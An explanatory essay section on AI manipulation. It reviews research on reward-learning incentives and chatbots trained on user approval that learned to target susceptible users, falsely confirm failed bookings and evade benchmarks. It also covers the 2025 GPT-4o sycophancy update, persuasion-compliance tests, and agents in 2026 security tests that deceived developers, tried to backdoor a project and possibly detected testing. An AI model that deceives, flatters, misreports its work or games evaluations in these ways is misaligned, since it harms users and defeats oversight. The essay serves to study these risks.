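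A swarm would also need thousands of accounts that survive a platform's checks. One proposed defence is to make users prove that they are human, which would make each fake account harder to create. Depending on how the proof works, it could expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as the Iranians whose Telegram messages that operation was collecting.

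## Whether AI systems learn to manipulate without being told to

People who run influence operations tell the AI what they want others to believe, as did most of the researchers in the experiments described earlier. But an AI might also manipulate people without such instructions, because its training happened to reward manipulation or because manipulation helped with some other task. This depends on the AI's tendency to manipulate as well as its ability, since an AI that is able to manipulate people may still have little tendency to do so.

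### How approval can reward manipulation

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Suppose part of the score comes from users who press a thumbs-up button. The model can get more of these by giving better answers, or by changing the user, or what the user knows, so that the same answer gets a better rating. Training can reinforce either behavior because it uses only the score.

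Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem in mathematical form. Let θ stand for the user's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and mood. Let R(a, θ) be the score that a user in state θ gives to an action a. A system that learns from ratings as they come in tries to maximise

*total score = R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + … + R(aₙ, θₙ)*

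The subscripts number the steps. Standard methods hold θ constant, but in practice the AI's early actions affect the user's later states, and the user gives the later scores while in those states.

In one example, a user named Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first time the AI shows him one, he scores it at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he gives each new theory +100. Leaving him alone scores zero, while converting him scores −100 + 100(n − 1) over n steps, or 800 over ten. With more than two steps, the highest-scoring plan is to convert him, even though the original Bob would have hated the idea.

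If every step were judged by Bob's original preferences, the AI would leave him alone, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep feeding him theories for ever. A therapy chatbot might likewise keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that a client would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and find that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the AI should often do nothing. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether influence is welcome, because the same scores could describe someone who hates their first run and then comes to love running. Most people would be glad of an assistant that got them to start.

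The argument shows that an incentive exists, not that any real system has manipulated users because of it. It applies better to feeds than to chatbots, because a feed's training may count a user's clicks over a long period, while a chatbot's feedback usually concerns one reply or a short conversation. Scoring only the short term is also a problem, because flattery works immediately and its harms come later. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) raises this concern about AI companions.

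### Chatbots that learned to pick out gullible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would discover such strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

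- Users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence liked encouragement, so the chatbot encouraged them and even offered advice on how to go about it.
- When a flight-booking tool failed, users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to put them off travelling.
- Users who were unsure about something harmful, such as trying smoking, gave higher ratings later if they did it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
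- Asked about politics, the chatbot agreed strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so it isn't very surprising that the chatbot learned it, though its safety training failed notably quickly. More worryingly, when the researchers made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It also did this when the background didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

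An example with invented numbers shows why training favours this. Suppose that 10,000 people use a chatbot and 200 of them are susceptible. The table gives the share of conversations that end in a thumbs-up.

| What the chatbot does | 9,800 ordinary users | 200 susceptible users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives honest advice to all | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encourages harmful plans in all | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
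| Encourages them only in susceptible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The third approach wins, and to the company it looks like a small improvement in customer satisfaction. Suppose someone rates the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 100. If the rating rises from 1 to 90 for the 2 per cent of users who are susceptible and stays at 1 for everyone else, the average rises only from 1 to 2.8. A standard benchmark might not detect even that increase, because its questions don't come from susceptible users. When Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same as the original model.

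Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's benchmark scores. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to nudging people into not booking, which is harder to spot.

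Language models played the gullible users in place of real people, and they may be much easier to please. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic, but say their results need only a small minority of users to behave this way. They also cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human approval taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

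### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder case occurred in a real product a few months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy.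 OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

As in Williams and colleagues' experiment, training GPT-4o on approval produced behaviour that users liked and standard tests missed. But the new GPT-4o seems to have been agreeable to nearly everyone, which is why people noticed within days. A model that flattered only 2 per cent of users might have stayed in place for much longer. OpenAI's explanation is also tentative, because the company made several changes at once and called its account an early assessment. Nobody has shown that the update led many people to believe or do anything in particular. The update is good evidence that training on approval can push a real product towards telling people what they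 want to hear, but weak evidence that it produces strategic manipulation.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. The company wrote in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The theory predicts this weakness, and the ratings of Claude conversations in an earlier section suggest that many users still reward agreement.

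### Training models to win customers and votes

A business could also train a model directly on sales. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between pairs of these messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. In the version shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to stick to the truth throughout.

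| Share of messages containing | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation of a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

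Nine of the ten rates went up. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, was an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts. That is a serious change for a company that publishes millions of posts, but about 95 per cent of Qwen's posts still contained no disinformation.

Dishonesty and success seem less closely linked than El and Zou suggest when they describe models as trading one for the other. Training made Qwen's sales pitches more misleading, but they beat the untrained model's only 50.5 per cent of the time, so the extra dishonesty barely helped. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Training on what an audience likes may make a model less careful with facts in general, whether or not the errors help it win. Some of the success carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925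 comparisons (56 per cent).

A model can also learn to mislead without saying anything false. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train models on "Bayesian persuasion", a branch of game theory about choosing which information to reveal. Suppose that 30 per cent of phones like Dana's will soon fail, and that owners buy a new one if they think the risk is at least 50 per cent. An assistant that warned only the owners of failing phones would sell to 30 per cent of all owners. If it also warned another 30 per cent whose phones were fine, half of its warnings would be correct. Even owners who knew exactly how the assistant worked would be right to think that a warning meant a 50 per cent risk, so 60 per cent of all owners would buy.

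Cheng and You found that a model with only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) could learn to persuade about as well as much larger ones. The result shows that training this kind of skill takes little computing power. But the listeners were again language models, so it doesn't show how well the skill would work on a person like Dana.

### Whether models agree to persuade people towards harm

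*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures how willing a model is to attempt persuasion. The test has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories that range from harmless facts to plainly harmful acts such as joining a terrorist group. Researchers instruct the tested model to persuade someone of a statement. A second model plays a person who disagrees, and a third judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion, regardless of its effect. Using a simulated person lets researchers test topics on which persuading real people would be unethical.

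The first results, from 2025, showed that leading models nearly always refused when someone asked for help with a crime, but many would try to talk another person into committing it. Even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of the plainly harmful cases.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a follow-up by Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), found that compliance with requests to persuade on these topics had fallen close to zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, however, complied with almost every request, including ones about torture and child sexual abuse, up from 35 per cent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers removed a line that called the exercise a research study and another that urged the model to try as hard as it could, Gemini 3 Pro still made the attempt 75 per cent of the time. Its compliance also varied with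 how much it reasoned before answering, from about 90 per cent at the low setting to 25 per cent at the high one.

So companies can nearly eliminate this behaviour if they work on it, but a new model can also do worse than the previous one. The improvement is narrow, though. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 per cent of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to argue for weakening human control over AI. This is consistent with the experiment in which the later Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always promoted a conspiracy theory when told to.

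This test measures obedience, since the model receives the harmful goal from someone else. Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro come closer to measuring the model's own tendency to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge look for eight tactics in the model's replies, including false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. The 8.8 per cent rate mentioned earlier is for the version without instructions to use such tactics, but that version still had a hidden goal. The researchers also counted tactics only in conversations about public policy, so the figure doesn't show how often Gemini would pressure someone who made an ordinary request, such as asking for a recipe.

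Google also compared Gemini 3 Pro with earlier models. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google reported that the new model was more inclined to manipulate but found no evidence that it was better at it. They point out that the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled on average, but the margins of error were so wide that the test could hardly have detected an improvement. Google's result is therefore only weak evidence that the new model was no better at manipulation.

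### Deceiving people to get a task done

A model can manipulate people without seeking their approval, because deceiving someone may be the quickest way to finish a task. In July 2026, an AI agent tried to win over the maintainer of a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to AISI's *Incident Report* and The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

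Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, then looked for similar behaviour in simulations. With its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers, and made harmless contributions before malicious ones, although nobody had told it to target these people. It did this more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

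This is the most direct evidence that a current model will deceive people without being told to. However, the deception served a narrow technical aim, and its targets were software developers, not users of a consumer product. The model may also have detected that it was in a simulation, which Souly and colleagues think could explain part of its behaviour. Tests can also understate the problem, if a model detects a test and behaves better than usual. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this problem in its chemical and biological tests, and it would affect tests of manipulation just as much.

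### How Google and OpenAI treat the risk

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to its list in September 2025. The definition covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

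The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires extra protection against theft for a model that reaches this threshold. Google must also judge that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before it releases the model to the public. It may consider whether rival models are just as capable and have fewer safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk.

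Google's manipulation threshold is based on what a model is able to do, and Google classes manipulation as misuse by outsiders. A model that had learned to exploit 2 per cent of its users with no outsider involved would not fit this category well. Google's framework covers misaligned models separately, through thresholds for stealth and for automating AI research.

In April 2025, the same month as the sycophantic update, OpenAI moved in the other direction and removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework. The original framework had tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as biological weapons, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion, as Cheng and You note. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

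There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision, because thresholds work best for sudden, severe harm that a company can measure before release, and persuasion is hard to measure that way. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls Google's own threshold "exploratory" and warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Akbulut and colleagues' results varied by subject and by country, with India differing from Britain and America in 22 of 24 comparisons, so it isn't obvious which result should count as crossing the threshold. The eight-week trial and the weak results of real campaigns also suggest that persuasion is a less urgent danger than biological weapons.

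The case for tracking is that abilities can grow quickly, and a company that has stopped measuring one may not notice. Small harms to individuals can also add up to a large harm to society. Tracking seems to put pressure on companies too. After researchers told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic how readily their models tried to persuade people towards harm, newer versions made far fewer attempts, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, although Gemini's attempts later increased again.

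Neither approach would have caught the GPT-4o update. A flattering model isn't necessarily a skilled persuader, so it could have stayed below any threshold for persuasive ability, and OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the update. A specific test for sycophancy would have had a much better chance of catching the problem, if failing it could block a release.

### The EU's ban and its code of practice

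Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Because the effect alone is enough, the ban can cover systems whose makers didn't plan to distort anyone's behaviour. The article also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation.

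The requirement of significant harm excludes ordinary advertising from the law, along with much else. If Dana's assistant frightened her into buying a phone she didn't need, she would lose a few hundred pounds, which a court might well not consider significant. The susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment would have suffered serious harm, but gullibility isn't one of the vulnerabilities the law lists, so their case would probably depend on the ban on manipulative techniques.

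Akbulut and colleagues argue that a company testing a model before release needs a broader standard, because it can observe what the model does but not yet how users are affected. They also hold that trying to bypass someone's judgement wrongs that person even if the attempt fails. But a law that punished every such attempt would be hard to enforce, because people disagree so much about what separates persuasion from manipulation.

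In 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies that sign it must assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI has signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation in Europe even though it no longer tracks that risk in its own framework.
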